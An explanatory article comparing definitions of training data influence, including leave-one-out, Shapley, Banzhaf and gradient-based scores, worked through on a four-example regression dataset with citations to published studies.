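# What counts as the influence of training data: leave-one-out, Shapley-style and gradient-based definitions compared

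## What it means for training data to influence a model

Training data attribution is the study of how individual training examples affect a trained model's behaviour. Given a model and one of its outputs, such as an estimated house price or a sentence from a chatbot, an attribution method assigns each training example a number, its influence on that output. Engineers use these numbers to find mislabelled examples and to trace a bad prediction back to the data behind it. Security researchers use them to look for examples planted by an attacker. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) describes another possible use, in which a consortium of hospitals divides reimbursement according to each site's contribution to a shared model.

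Before modern neural networks, statisticians in the 1960s and 1970s studied how far a single unusual observation could pull a fitted line. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) give an example in their survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*. Most of their points lie along y = 2x, but adding one at x = 5 and y = 1.2 tilts the least-squares line so much that it predicts all the training values poorly.

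The influence of a training example can mean how the model changes when we delete the example and refit, as when we drop an outlier and refit a line. It can also mean what the example adds on average across many smaller training sets, how the model responds to a slight change in the example's weight, or how the output changed at the training steps that used the example. These definitions can give different numbers for the same example and model, even when each is computed exactly.

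### Models, losses and gradients

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In supervised learning, the main subject of *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024), the training set is a list of inputs paired with their desired outputs. A loss function measures how far a prediction is from the desired output. The average loss over the training set is the training loss, also called the empirical risk, and training is the search for parameters that make it small.

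That search usually runs on gradients. The gradient of a loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves the parameters a small distance the opposite way, over and over:

new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient,

where η is the step size, or learning rate. In stochastic gradient descent each step uses the gradient of one example or a small batch instead of the whole training set. Under either version a training example affects the parameters only through its gradients. For the squared loss, ½(f(x) − y)², the gradient carries the factor f(x) − y, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) works out, so an example that the model already fits exactly exerts no pull at all.

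The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It describes curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Where the curvature is high, a small shift in a parameter raises the loss a lot, so the rest of the data strongly constrains that parameter. If the loss is bowl-shaped, with one lowest point, the Hessian there can also be used to estimate how far that point would move if the training loss changed slightly. Petersen and Zech point out that the training loss of a neural network is typically not convex, meaning not bowl-shaped, so gradient descent is not generally guaranteed to reach the lowest point. Where it ends up can depend on where it started and on the order of the examples.

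Retraining means running the whole training procedure again from the beginning, usually on altered data. It is the most direct way to learn what an example did, but repeating it for each of millions of examples takes too much computation for a large model. The results can also be hard to interpret. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* shows two copies of AlexNet, an image classifier, trained on datasets that differ in a single image. The distance between their parameters keeps growing during training, although more and more slowly. One image can therefore affect the parameters, but whether it matters for any particular prediction depends on what one decides to measure.

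### Three choices behind every score

A definition of influence must specify which behaviour to measure, what to compare the example's actual role with, and whether the score describes one trained model or a training procedure. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turn a similar list into a formal definition. They treat influence as the change in a behaviour under an intervention on the example, where a training process turns the intervention into a new model. An example's influence has no definite value unless the behaviour, the intervention and the training process are all specified.

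The behaviour has to be a number, usually one measured on a query (also called the test example), which is the input whose prediction or loss is being explained. Many methods measure the loss on the query by default. Others measure the prediction or a logit, the raw score a classifier gives a class before converting scores to probabilities. Li and colleagues found that this choice changes the ranking of training examples. They used a simple classifier of clothing images whose training loss has a single lowest point, held everything else fixed, and computed the changes exactly. Ranking training images by their effect on the query's logit gave a significantly different order from ranking them by their effect on its loss.

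The same team then fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on science questions, after giving some training examples wrong answers and others explanations that did not match the question. Scores based on the answer token detected the wrong-answer examples well, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.64 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Scores based on the loss over the explanation reached only 0.11 to 0.13. For the mismatched explanations, the explanation loss worked better. One gradient method reached 0.596 with it and 0.242 with a measure of how strongly the model favored the answer over the alternatives. Someone who asks which data caused a response, without specifying a part of the response, may therefore get the data that influenced a different part from the one they care about.

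Defining an example's actual role also requires a comparison. The natural choice is to compare with a dataset that lacks the example, but one can equally use a dataset in which the example has slightly less weight, or one in which most of the other data is missing as well. The definition must also specify how the model gets from the altered data to its new parameters. It might retrain from scratch, move to a nearby optimum, or take a single step. In another test on the clothing classifier, Li and colleagues found that the ranking from one gradient step on each example was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking from a slight reweighting followed by full re-optimization.

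The comparison is harder to define when the model's own behaviour determines what data it receives next, as in a system that learns by acting. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that changing one past observation can change the data that follows, so a comparison that holds the recorded data fixed leaves out part of the effect.

Training normally starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data can produce different models. An influence score may therefore describe one particular trained model, or it may describe the training procedure by averaging over possible runs, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call expected influence. The better choice depends on the purpose of the score. A person refused a loan wants to know about the model used in that decision, whereas an attacker who plants examples in a public dataset cannot know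 the random choices in advance and so wants examples that work on average.

However, an average can hide some of an example's influence. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue for considering the whole distribution of outcomes over training runs. In a small one-dimensional regression, they found that the example whose removal most shifted the average prediction was not the one whose removal most changed the distribution. Removing the second example moved the average only modestly but made the retrained models' predictions differ sharply from one another, so the usual average-based measure would rate it as fairly unimportant.

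### The target quantity and its estimators

Together, these choices determine a target quantity, which is the number that a definition of influence specifies. An estimator is a computation that approximates that number, usually without retraining. The two are easy to confuse because the literature often uses one name for both. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* calls separating them a major methodological lesson of recent work, and cites a finding by Bae and colleagues that practical influence-function calculations can track something other than the effect of removing an example and retraining.

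The distinction matters most when two methods disagree. If they share a target, at least one is inaccurate, though the disagreement doesn't show which. If their targets differ, both may be accurate. Li and colleagues think researchers have too often attributed such conflicts to approximation error, and their experiments separate the two sources of disagreement. The ranking differences described above came from different targets, because the quantities compared were exact. To isolate approximation error, they fixed the target as the effect of one gradient step and compared the true effect with a linear estimate of it. As the step grew, agreement fell for the query loss, which curves as the parameters move, but stayed high for the logit, which in that classifier is a linear function of the parameters. A better estimator would reduce the error for the loss, but it would not resolve disagreements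 caused by different targets.

### Which way the sign points

An example has positive influence if it raised the measured prediction or, where the measured behaviour is a loss, lowered the loss on the query, and negative influence if it did the reverse. Hammoudeh and Lowd use the same sign convention for losses, and call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents.

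Calling an example's influence positive or negative does not imply that the example is good or bad data. Suppose a training example pushes a house-price estimate from 300,000 up to 320,000. Its influence on the prediction is positive. If the house sold for 300,000, its influence on the loss is negative, because the estimate got worse. Published formulas also differ in sign. Mlodozeniec and colleagues always subtract the measurement without the example from the measurement with it, so when they measure a loss, a positive score marks an example that raised it. Li and colleagues give a positive score when the intervention increases the behaviour, so if the intervention is removal, an example that supports a prediction scores below zero. Comparing scores across papers without checking the sign convention can make the examples that most support a prediction look like the ones that most oppose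 it.

### Why the survey calls some definitions orthogonal

Hammoudeh and Lowd open their survey by calling the field's definitions of influence "various, and in places orthogonal". "Orthogonal" refers mainly to TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. TracIn measures an example's influence as the change in query loss at the training steps that used it.

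The difference is easier to see in a table where each row is a possible training set, each column is a moment in training, and each cell holds the model's prediction for the query. Most definitions compare cells in the final column to measure how the finished model would differ if the training set, or an example's weight in it, were different. TracIn compares successive cells in a single row, the one for the training set actually used. The two comparisons are "orthogonal" in the sense that one runs down the table and the other runs across it, but the resulting scores may still be statistically related.

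TracIn differs from the other methods in what it measures. HyDRA, another method in the survey, also uses the training history, following the parameters step by step, but it does so to estimate what removing an example would have done. The division is also less clear in practice than in the ideal definition. Garima and colleagues note that the version of TracIn that uses only a few saved snapshots of the parameters can be read as estimating what the example would have done had training visited it at each snapshot. Li and colleagues go further and fit methods of this kind into the same scheme of interventions as all the others.

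### A dataset small enough to work by hand

Four training examples are enough to bring the definitions into conflict. The model has two inputs and two parameters,

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

and uses the squared loss ½(f(x) − y)². Training starts from w₁ = w₂ = 0 and continues until the model fits the data.

| Item | Input x | Desired output y |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| A2 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| A3 | (1, 0) | 1 |
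| B | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Query | (1, 1) | none needed |

A1, A2 and A3 are identical copies. The measured behaviour is the prediction for the query, which is simply w₁ + w₂, so the query needs no desired output of its own. Adding up the four losses (averaging them would only rescale the step size) gives a training loss of

½[3(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²].

This loss is lowest at w₁ = w₂ = 1. Its Hessian has 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the loss curves three times as sharply along w₁ as along w₂, because three examples constrain w₁ and only one constrains w₂.

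With a step size of 0.1 and all four examples in every step, the first step takes the weights from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.1) and the prediction from 0 to 0.4. After the second step, the weights are (0.51, 0.19) and the prediction is 0.70. Each step moves w₁ 30 per cent of the remaining distance to its limit and w₂ 10 per cent. After fifty steps the prediction is about 1.995, and it approaches 2 as training continues.

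Starting the weights at zero is part of the specification. The A examples have gradients only along w₁ and the B examples only along w₂, so a weight keeps its starting value if no example has a gradient along it. With all four examples, the starting point doesn't affect the end result, because only the weights (1, 1) fit them all. On some smaller training sets, infinitely many pairs of weights fit equally well, and the starting point determines which pair training reaches.

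The copies are also deliberate, because Garima and colleagues single out copies and near copies as a case in which crediting examples over the course of training and deleting one example lead to different conclusions. Here the duplication is complete, and there is no noise, mislabelled data or doubt about what the finished model predicts to complicate the comparison.

Training on only these four examples changes the prediction for the query from 0 to 2. How much of the 2 should be attributed to A1, to each of its copies, and to B? Do the shares have to add up to 2?

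## Leave-one-out: the effect of removing an example

The most direct way to find out how much A1 contributed to the prediction of 2 is to delete it, train again on the other three examples and see how far the prediction moves. The change is A1's leave-one-out influence. For a training set D, the leave-one-out influence of example i on a prediction is

prediction after training on D − prediction after training on D without i.

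For a loss, the subtraction runs the other way round, to keep the same sign convention.

### Origins in regression

The leave-one-out idea comes from early statistical work on unusual observations. In the 1970s, analysts looked for two separate warning signs. The first was the residual, the gap between the observed and fitted values. The second was what statisticians now call leverage, which measures how strongly the fitted value at a point depends on the value observed there. In their university lecture *Instance explanations*, Covert and Lee (2022) describe leverage as a rate of change. If an observation has leverage 0.3, raising its observed value by 1 raises its fitted value by 0.3. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and is high for observations with unusual inputs.

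Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, combined residual size and leverage by measuring how far deleting an observation moves the fitted coefficients. An observation with leverage 0.9 can move them as far as one with leverage 0.25 whose residual, relative to its standard error, is about five times as large. In employment data for 1947 to 1962, 1956 had the largest residual by that standard, but deleting 1951 moved the coefficients most. Hammoudeh and Lowd date leave-one-out influence to the "case deletion diagnostics" in Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982), though the 1977 paper already contains the idea.

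Measuring every deletion seems to require n + 1 regressions for n observations. Cook used an algebraic identity that needs only the regression on the full data. For the prediction on a query q, it gives

influence of i = (x_qᵀ H⁻¹ x_i) × r_i / (1 − h_i).

Here x_q and x_i are the inputs of the query and the training example, r_i is the residual (desired output minus prediction), and h_i is the leverage, which equals x_iᵀ H⁻¹ x_i. H is the Hessian of the summed squared loss. The fraction r_i / (1 − h_i) is the error the model would make on example i if it had never trained on it. The residual alone is smaller in magnitude than that error, because training on example i has already moved the model's prediction towards the desired output. The factor in front of the fraction converts the error on example i into a change at the query.

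Suppose A1's desired output in the four-example dataset is 4 instead of 1. Then w₁ becomes the average of 4, 1 and 1, which is 2, and the model predicts 3 for the query. A1 has a residual of 2 and a leverage of 1/3, so the fraction in the formula is 2 / (1 − 1/3) = 3. This matches the error on A1 of a model trained without it, which would predict 1 from the other two copies where A1 has 4. The factor in front of the fraction is 1/3, so A1's influence is 1. Retraining without A1 gives the same result, as w₁ falls from 2 to 1 and the query prediction falls from 3 to 2.

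### The worked example

With the original desired outputs, the deletions give these results.

| Removed | Weights after retraining | Prediction for the query | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 1) | 2 | |
| A1, A2 or A3 alone | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| B alone | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| A1, A2 and A3 together | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The closed form agrees for the copies, since their residuals are zero. It is undefined for B, which has a residual of 0 and a leverage of 1, making the fraction 0/0. Cook warned about this case, which arises when the remaining data cannot determine all the coefficients. Without B, w₂ stays at its starting value of zero and the prediction drops to 1.

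The four individual scores add up to 1, although training raised the prediction by 2. The scores don't have to add up to the whole effect of training, because each one compares the full dataset with a dataset that lacks one example, and none of these comparisons removes all the data. Deleting only A1 would leave the prediction at 2, so its score of 0 is correct. The joint effect of the three copies appears only in their group influence, which measures the effect of removing all three at once.

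Deleting the examples one after another, in the order A1, A2, A3, B, lowers the prediction by 0, 0, 1 and 1. These drops add up to 2, but A3 is credited with the copies' entire effect only because it was the last copy deleted.

The copies' influence of zero also depends on how long training lasts. With three copies, each step closes 30 per cent of the remaining gap between w₁ and its final value. With two copies, each step closes only 20 per cent. After two steps w₁ is 0.51 with A1 and 0.36 without it, so if training stopped there, A1's influence would be 0.15. After fifty steps the difference is about 0.00001. A redundant example can still speed up learning, but leave-one-out influence reflects this only if training ends early.

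### Retraining noise

Starting the weights at zero made every run on the same data identical. Suppose instead that each run draws the starting value of w₂ at random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training on all four examples still gives a prediction of 2. But without B, w₂ keeps its starting value c, so the prediction is 1 + c and B's measured influence is 1 − c. One retraining might give an influence of 0.2 and another 1.9. The average over many runs approaches 1, B's expected influence.

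In this example, the average of R independent runs has a standard error of 1/√R. Reaching a standard error of σ therefore takes 1/σ² runs, or 100 runs for 0.1 and 10,000 for 0.01. The amount of noise is different in a neural network, but the number of runs still grows as 1/σ², and every training example needs its own set of runs. For a dataset of 50,000 examples and a standard error of 0.1, the total is on the order of five million training runs.

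In practice, researchers use far fewer runs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes averaging five or more runs per altered dataset as common practice. It also points out that a single run supplies the outputs for all queries, so the noise is correlated across queries. An unusual run can shift the scores for many queries at once, and testing more queries will not necessarily average out the error.

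Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how often the noise hides the effect. They trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits or 500 photographs, removed each training image in turn, and tested whether the change in loss on each test image differed from zero. A p-value below 0.05 conventionally counts as a detectable effect. When the starting weights varied between runs, the average p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs. When only the batches varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487. A well-calibrated test should average about 0.5 on pure noise, so 0.692 is suspiciously high, and the contrast between the settings deserves more weight than the exact figures.

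Larger models did worse. When only the batches varied, the average for the digits rose from 0.025 in a two-layer network to 0.786 in a vision transformer, a much larger model in which the team trained only a small added part. Some pairs of training and test images showed a stable effect in nearly every setting, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution scores only for such pairs.

Pairing each deletion run with a full-data run reduces the noise. *LoRIF* (2026) did this with the small language model GPT-2, giving both runs the same starting weights, order of examples and batches. Deleting an example shrank its batch from eight examples to seven and left later batches unchanged. The experiment still used 50 random seeds, so measuring 50 training examples took 2,550 runs.

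### One model or a training procedure

The score can differ considerably depending on whether it is defined for one trained model or for a training procedure. B's influence on a model that started from w₂ = 0.8 is 0.2, whereas its expected influence is 1.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, make the distinction precise. Suppose a method predicts the output of a model trained on altered data. Its expected squared error over training runs is

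(prediction − average output)² + variance of the output between runs.

A better method can reduce the first term but not the variance, because nothing in the dataset determines which run will occur. Ilyas and Engstrom conclude that standard attribution can be used to answer questions about a training procedure but not about an individual model. Their alternative, single-model attribution, fixes the starting weights and the data order, so the variance is zero and any change in the output comes from the change in the data. Averaging the results of a perfect single-model method over seeds would also give the expected influence, but the expected influence does not show what happened in any one run.

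Fixing the seed gives a definite answer, but it may not be informative. If training is very sensitive to small changes, deleting an example can lead to a different solution for reasons that have little to do with what the example contains. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore restrict their method to training procedures that respond smoothly to changes in the weights of the examples, and they acknowledge that many standard procedures do not. The definition must also specify how to remove the example. Leaving a gap in one batch and reshuffling the remaining data are both reasonable, but they can produce different models.

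The average can also hide B's influence completely. If the starting values of w₂ had mean 1 instead of 0, B's expected influence would be zero, yet removing B would make the prediction vary from run to run instead of always being 2. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found such cases in their small regression and among handwritten digits. Their method picked out training images predicted to change the output's variance a lot but its mean only a little, and retraining confirmed the predictions.

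### Feldman and Zhang's subsampling estimator

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a way to use the same set of retrained models for all the examples. They wanted to measure memorisation, which they define as the probability that a model classifies an example correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. If models label a photograph correctly 100 per cent of the time when it is in the training set and 20 per cent of the time when it is not, its memorisation score is 0.8. The score is the example's leave-one-out influence on itself, averaged over the randomness of training.

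One method trains each model on a random 70 per cent of the data instead of removing examples one by one. An example's score is the query accuracy of the models trained with it minus that of the models trained without it. Every model contributes to every example's score, so the number of runs no longer grows with the size of the dataset.

Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models each for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and 2,000 for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Of 4,000 models, about 2,800 include a given example and 1,200 exclude it, which keeps the standard error of the difference between the two groups below 0.02. Retraining directly with each of 50,000 examples left out in turn would take millions of runs to reach a standard error of even 0.1.

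About 32 per cent of ImageNet training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Some were mislabelled or ambiguous, and others were correct but unusual. Removing all these high-scoring images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. The memorised images were therefore more useful than average, even though some were mislabelled.

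Feldman and Zhang explain this by the long tail of rare cases in natural data. A rare kind of image may appear only once in the training set, and a model that memorises it will do better on similar test images. To test this explanation, they searched for pairs of images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 0.15. They found 35 such pairs in MNIST, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. Of the 1,462 test images in the ImageNet pairs, 1,298 were paired with only one training image. An earlier team had searched MNIST for individually influential training images without success, which Feldman and Zhang take as a sign that direct leave-one-out retraining is too noisy to find them with a feasible amount of computation.

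They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images in these pairs. Accuracy on the paired test images fell from 72.1 to 45.4 per cent. Overall accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points, and those test images accounted for nearly all of the drop. This is good evidence that the scores measure real effects, because it comes from a separate set of retrained models. It is less clear that every pair reflects a rare kind of object, because the highest scores, above 0.4, almost always belonged to near duplicates or to photographs from the same series.

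Retraining only a network's last layer takes less compute than retraining all of it, but it failed to capture most of the effect of removing an example. Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on each random subset. The number of images with memorisation scores above 0.25 fell from 18,099 with full retraining to 38. The other layers had already been trained on every image, including those left out of the subset, so most of each image's influence remained in the model after the image was removed.

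### What the random subsets change

The estimator averages over thousands of models that differ in their training data, starting weights and batches, so it measures an example's expected influence on the training procedure rather than on any single trained model. Hammoudeh and Lowd show that, for large datasets and many models, the result approaches the example's average leave-one-out influence across random training sets of the chosen size.

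That makes it a different quantity from strict leave-one-out influence, even with unlimited computing power. In the four-example dataset, three training sets of two examples include A1. A1 adds nothing alongside A2 or A3 and adds 1 alongside B, so its average is 1/3. B always adds 1. In training sets of three examples, A1 is always accompanied by at least one other copy, so its score returns to 0.

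The 70 per cent subsets in Feldman and Zhang's experiments have the same effect on a smaller scale. If a large dataset contains three copies of an example, a subset has about a 9 per cent chance (0.3 × 0.3) of omitting any given two. Each copy would therefore receive about 9 per cent of the credit it would get as the only copy, instead of none. Models trained on these subsets are also weaker. On CIFAR-100 they reached 72.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.9 per cent for a model trained on everything.

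Feldman and Zhang chose subsets of 70 per cent of the data as a compromise, since larger subsets come closer to leave-one-out influence but leave fewer models trained without each example. Subsets of half the data would give something close to the Banzhaf value, an average in which every subset has equal weight. Feldman and Zhang describe this average but call it the Shapley value, which instead gives equal weight to every subset size. The subset size is part of the definition of the score, not just a setting of the estimator.

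### Is deleting one example the right comparison?

Hammoudeh and Lowd note that people without technical training can understand leave-one-out influence, and that researchers have used it for that reason in work on the fairness of automated decisions. It applies to any kind of model because it only requires training twice, and it makes no assumption about the shape of the loss. It also describes the effect of something a person could actually do, such as dropping a suspect record or deleting someone's data at their request. This is partly why so many methods that need less computation, including influence functions, aim to approximate it.

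The main objection is that deleting one example from a large dataset usually changes almost nothing. Covert and Lee say in their lecture that "Removing individual samples is not informative". In linear regression, for example, the leverages of all the training examples add up to the number of parameters. In the four-example dataset, three leverages of 1/3 and one of 1 add up to 2. If the data grows a thousandfold while the number of parameters stays fixed, the average leverage falls to a thousandth of its former value, and the effect of a typical deletion shrinks with it. Retraining noise need not shrink, and if it stays constant while the effect falls in proportion to 1/n, detecting the effect with ten times as much data takes a hundred times as many runs per example.

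Experiments on neural networks also suggest that removing one example usually has little effect. When Nguyen and colleagues enlarged their training sets, the scores eventually became small for all pairs of images. Feldman and Zhang found pairs in which a single training example still matters a great deal, but these cover only about 3 per cent of ImageNet's test images. For the rest, no training image met both of their thresholds.

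The objection combines two complaints. One is that small effects are hard to measure, and better estimators or more computing power would help with that. The other is that a score of zero seems wrong for A1. Better measurement would not change that score, because deleting A1 has exactly zero effect. Someone who wants to know which data the model learned w₁ from is asking a different question, and the answer has to include the copies.

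One response is to remove groups of examples instead of single ones. Removing A1, A2 and A3 together reveals their combined effect, but we have to know beforehand that they belong together. Searching for such groups is hard because a dataset of 50,000 examples contains about 1.25 billion pairs and far more groups of three. Even when the right group is known, the deletion test measures only its total influence and gives no rule for dividing that influence among the members.

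## Shapley and Banzhaf values: average contribution over many training sets

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in game theory for fairly dividing what players earn together. The same rule can divide the copies' group influence of 1 among them. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, were among the first to apply it to machine learning. They treat the training examples as the players and the trained model's performance as the earnings, and call the resulting scores Data Shapley.

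### Averaging over subsets or over orderings

Let v(S) be the measured behaviour after training on a subset S of the data. Most of the literature calls v the utility function. When the behaviour is a loss, v is minus the loss, so that higher is better. The marginal contribution of example i to a subset S that lacks it is v(S with i) − v(S). Leave-one-out influence is the marginal contribution of i to the set of all other examples.

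The Shapley value uses every subset. For each size k from 0 to n − 1, take the average marginal contribution of i over all subsets of that size. Then average the n results:

Shapley value of i = (1/n) × Σₖ (average of v(S with i) − v(S) over subsets S of size k without i).

For A1 in the four-example dataset, the calculation is short.

| Size of S | Subsets without A1 | A1's marginal contributions | Average |
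|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no data | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | {A2}, {A3}, {B} | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | {A2, A3}, {A2, B}, {A3, B} | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 3 | {A2, A3, B} | 0 | 0 |

The last column averages 1/3, and A2 and A3 have the same Shapley value. B adds 1 to every subset, so its value is 1. The four values add up to 2, which is the total effect of training on the prediction.

The Shapley value can also be computed by adding the examples to the training set one at a time, retraining after each addition, and recording how much v changes when example i is added. Averaging this change over all n! orders gives the value. A1 changes the prediction by 1 if it is added before both other copies and by 0 otherwise. It comes first among the copies in 8 of the 24 orders, so its Shapley value is again 1/3.

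The two procedures agree because a given subset has the same weight in both. In a random order, example i is equally likely to be in any of the n places, so the number of examples ahead of it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1. If k examples are ahead of it, they are equally likely to be any k of the other n − 1 examples, so each subset gets the same weight as in the formula.

The orderings also explain why the scores add up. Within a single order, the changes sum to v on all the data minus v on the empty set, so their averages over all orders have the same sum. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) states the total as this difference. Many other papers write it as v on all the data, which is the same only if v is zero on the empty set. If an untrained classifier is right half the time and the trained one 90 per cent of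 the time, the scores sum to 40 percentage points, not 90.

### Banzhaf, Beta Shapley and the other semivalues

The Banzhaf value gives every subset equal weight, whatever its size:

Banzhaf value of i = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ (v(S with i) − v(S)), summed over all subsets S without i.

A1 adds 1 to two of the eight subsets that lack it, the empty set and {B}, so its Banzhaf value is 1/4. B's is 1, and the four scores add up to 1.75. Wang and Jia (2022) proposed this score for training data in *Data Banzhaf*. They trace it to Lionel Penrose's 1946 work on voting power, which John Banzhaf reinvented in 1964 and James Coleman again in 1971.

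Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out all have the same form. Each takes the average marginal contribution at every subset size, then combines these averages using weights that add up to 1. Scores of this form are semivalues, and they differ only in the weights. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, introduced a family of them with two adjustable parameters, α and β. The weight on size k is

C(n − 1, k) × B(k + β, n − 1 − k + α) / B(α, β),

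where C(n − 1, k) is the number of subsets of that size and B is the Beta function from probability theory. Setting both parameters to 1 gives the Shapley value. Raising α moves weight towards small subsets, while raising β moves it towards large ones, so that the score approaches leave-one-out influence.

| Score | Weights on sizes 0, 1, 2, 3 | Each copy of A | B | Sum of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
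| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Beta(1, 4) | 1/35, 4/35, 10/35, 20/35 | 1/15 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Banzhaf | 1/8, 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 | 1/4 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Shapley | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Beta(4, 1) | 20/35, 10/35, 4/35, 1/35 | 2/3 | 1 | 3 |

B's score never changes, because B adds the same amount to every subset, but a copy's score depends on how often the other copies are missing from the subset.

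*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) treats these scores as special cases of one quantity, the average marginal effect. Each of the other examples joins the training set with probability p, and the average marginal effect of i is its expected marginal contribution, averaged over a chosen distribution of p. Fixing p at 1/2 gives the Banzhaf value, and fixing it at 1 gives leave-one-out influence. Drawing p uniformly between 0 and 1 makes every subset size equally likely, so it gives the Shapley value.

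For a given p, A1 adds something only when both other copies are absent, which happens with probability (1 − p)². This probability is 0 at p = 1, 0.09 at the 70 per cent that Feldman and Zhang used in their experiments, and 1/4 at p = 1/2. Averaged over all p, it is 1/3. The scores for A1 differ only in how much of the remaining data is assumed to be present.

### Estimating the averages

Exact calculation requires training a model on every subset of the data. The four-example dataset has 16 subsets, and a dataset of 50 examples has more than 10¹⁵.

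Ghorbani and Zou use a method called truncated Monte Carlo to estimate Shapley values from a sample of random orders. In each order, they add examples one at a time, retraining after each, and stop once performance is within a set tolerance of the performance on the full data. The remaining examples in that order get a contribution of zero. In the order B, A3, A2, A1, for instance, the prediction reaches 2 after two examples, so there is no need to train on three or four. Truncation skips the runs on the largest training sets, but it biases the estimates by replacing small late contributions with zeros.

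For one type of model, no sampling is necessary. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a query the label of the closest training examples, so it has no parameters to fit. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019) showed how to compute its Shapley values exactly, in time proportional to n log n. With a single neighbour, let v be 1 if the nearest example in the subset has the query's label and 0 otherwise. Sort the examples from nearest to farthest, and let cᵢ be 1 if example i has the query's label and 0 if not. The farthest example can only matter when it is alone, so its value is cₙ/n. The others follow from

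value of i = value of (i + 1) + (cᵢ − cᵢ₊₁)/i.

Exchanging the i-th nearest example for the next nearest changes the result only if none of the i − 1 nearer examples is present, which has probability 1/i under Shapley weights. The experiments covered up to 10 million data points. Researchers also use nearest-neighbour scores as a substitute for the scores of neural networks, but Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) object in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* that nobody knows how closely the substitute matches the original model.

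Wang and Jia estimate the Banzhaf value by training models on random subsets that include each example with probability 1/2. Like Feldman and Zhang, they then compare the average results of models trained with and without each example. The number of runs needed to keep the error for all examples below a fixed bound grows only with log n, whereas sampling subsets separately for each example requires about n times as many. Wang and Jia prove that the Shapley value can't be expressed as a difference of two such averages, however the random subsets are chosen.

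### Regression on random subsets

*Datamodels* (2022) trains many models on random subsets of the training data, then fits a linear regression that predicts a model's output on one query from the list of examples in its training set. Each example's score is its coefficient in the regression. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the predictions almost perfectly matched the outputs of neural networks trained on new random subsets. These outputs were averaged over 100 networks per subset, which removed most of the training noise.

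For the four-example dataset, with each example included half the time, the best-fitting regression is

prediction ≈ 0.5 + 0.25 × (number of copies of A) + 1 × (1 if B is present, otherwise 0).

Its coefficients are the Banzhaf values. Wang and Jia point out that this holds for any dataset if each example is included independently with probability 1/2 and the regression has no penalty on large coefficients. The fit is not exact, because a linear formula cannot express that a second copy adds nothing. It gives 2.25 for the full dataset, where the true prediction is 2, and 0.5 for no data, where the true prediction is 0. The success on CIFAR-10 was on subsets drawn in the same way as those used for the fit, so it doesn't show that the coefficients would predict the effect of deleting one image from the full dataset.

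Lin and colleagues use regression to estimate the average marginal effect. For each subset, they draw p from a short list of values and include each training example with probability p. They code an example as a number proportional to 1/p if it is present and −1/(1 − p) if it is absent, instead of 1 and 0. This rescaling makes each coefficient equal to the average marginal effect, up to a known constant, and prevents some values of p from counting more than others. They fit the regression with LASSO, which sets most coefficients to zero. If only k examples matter for the query, the number of training runs needed then grows with k log n. The assumption that few examples matter suits a search for a few poisoned examples better than a typical query, whose answer may depend slightly on many examples.

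### The argument that the Shapley value is the right definition

Data Shapley spread quickly after 2019, and according to *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) it is increasingly a standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in healthcare. Its advocates rely on a mathematical result about uniqueness. Wang, Mittal and colleagues write that it "eliminates the uncertainty and ambiguity" about which attribution framework to use. Written out in full, the argument runs:

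1. Every subset of the training data has a definite v, and these values are relevant to the influence of each example.
2. Influence scores should satisfy four axioms: null player, symmetry, linearity and efficiency.
3. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four.
4. Therefore the Shapley value is the right score.

The axioms are as follows.

- **Null player:** an example that never changes v, whichever subset it joins, scores zero.
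- **Symmetry:** two examples that make the same difference to every subset without them score the same.
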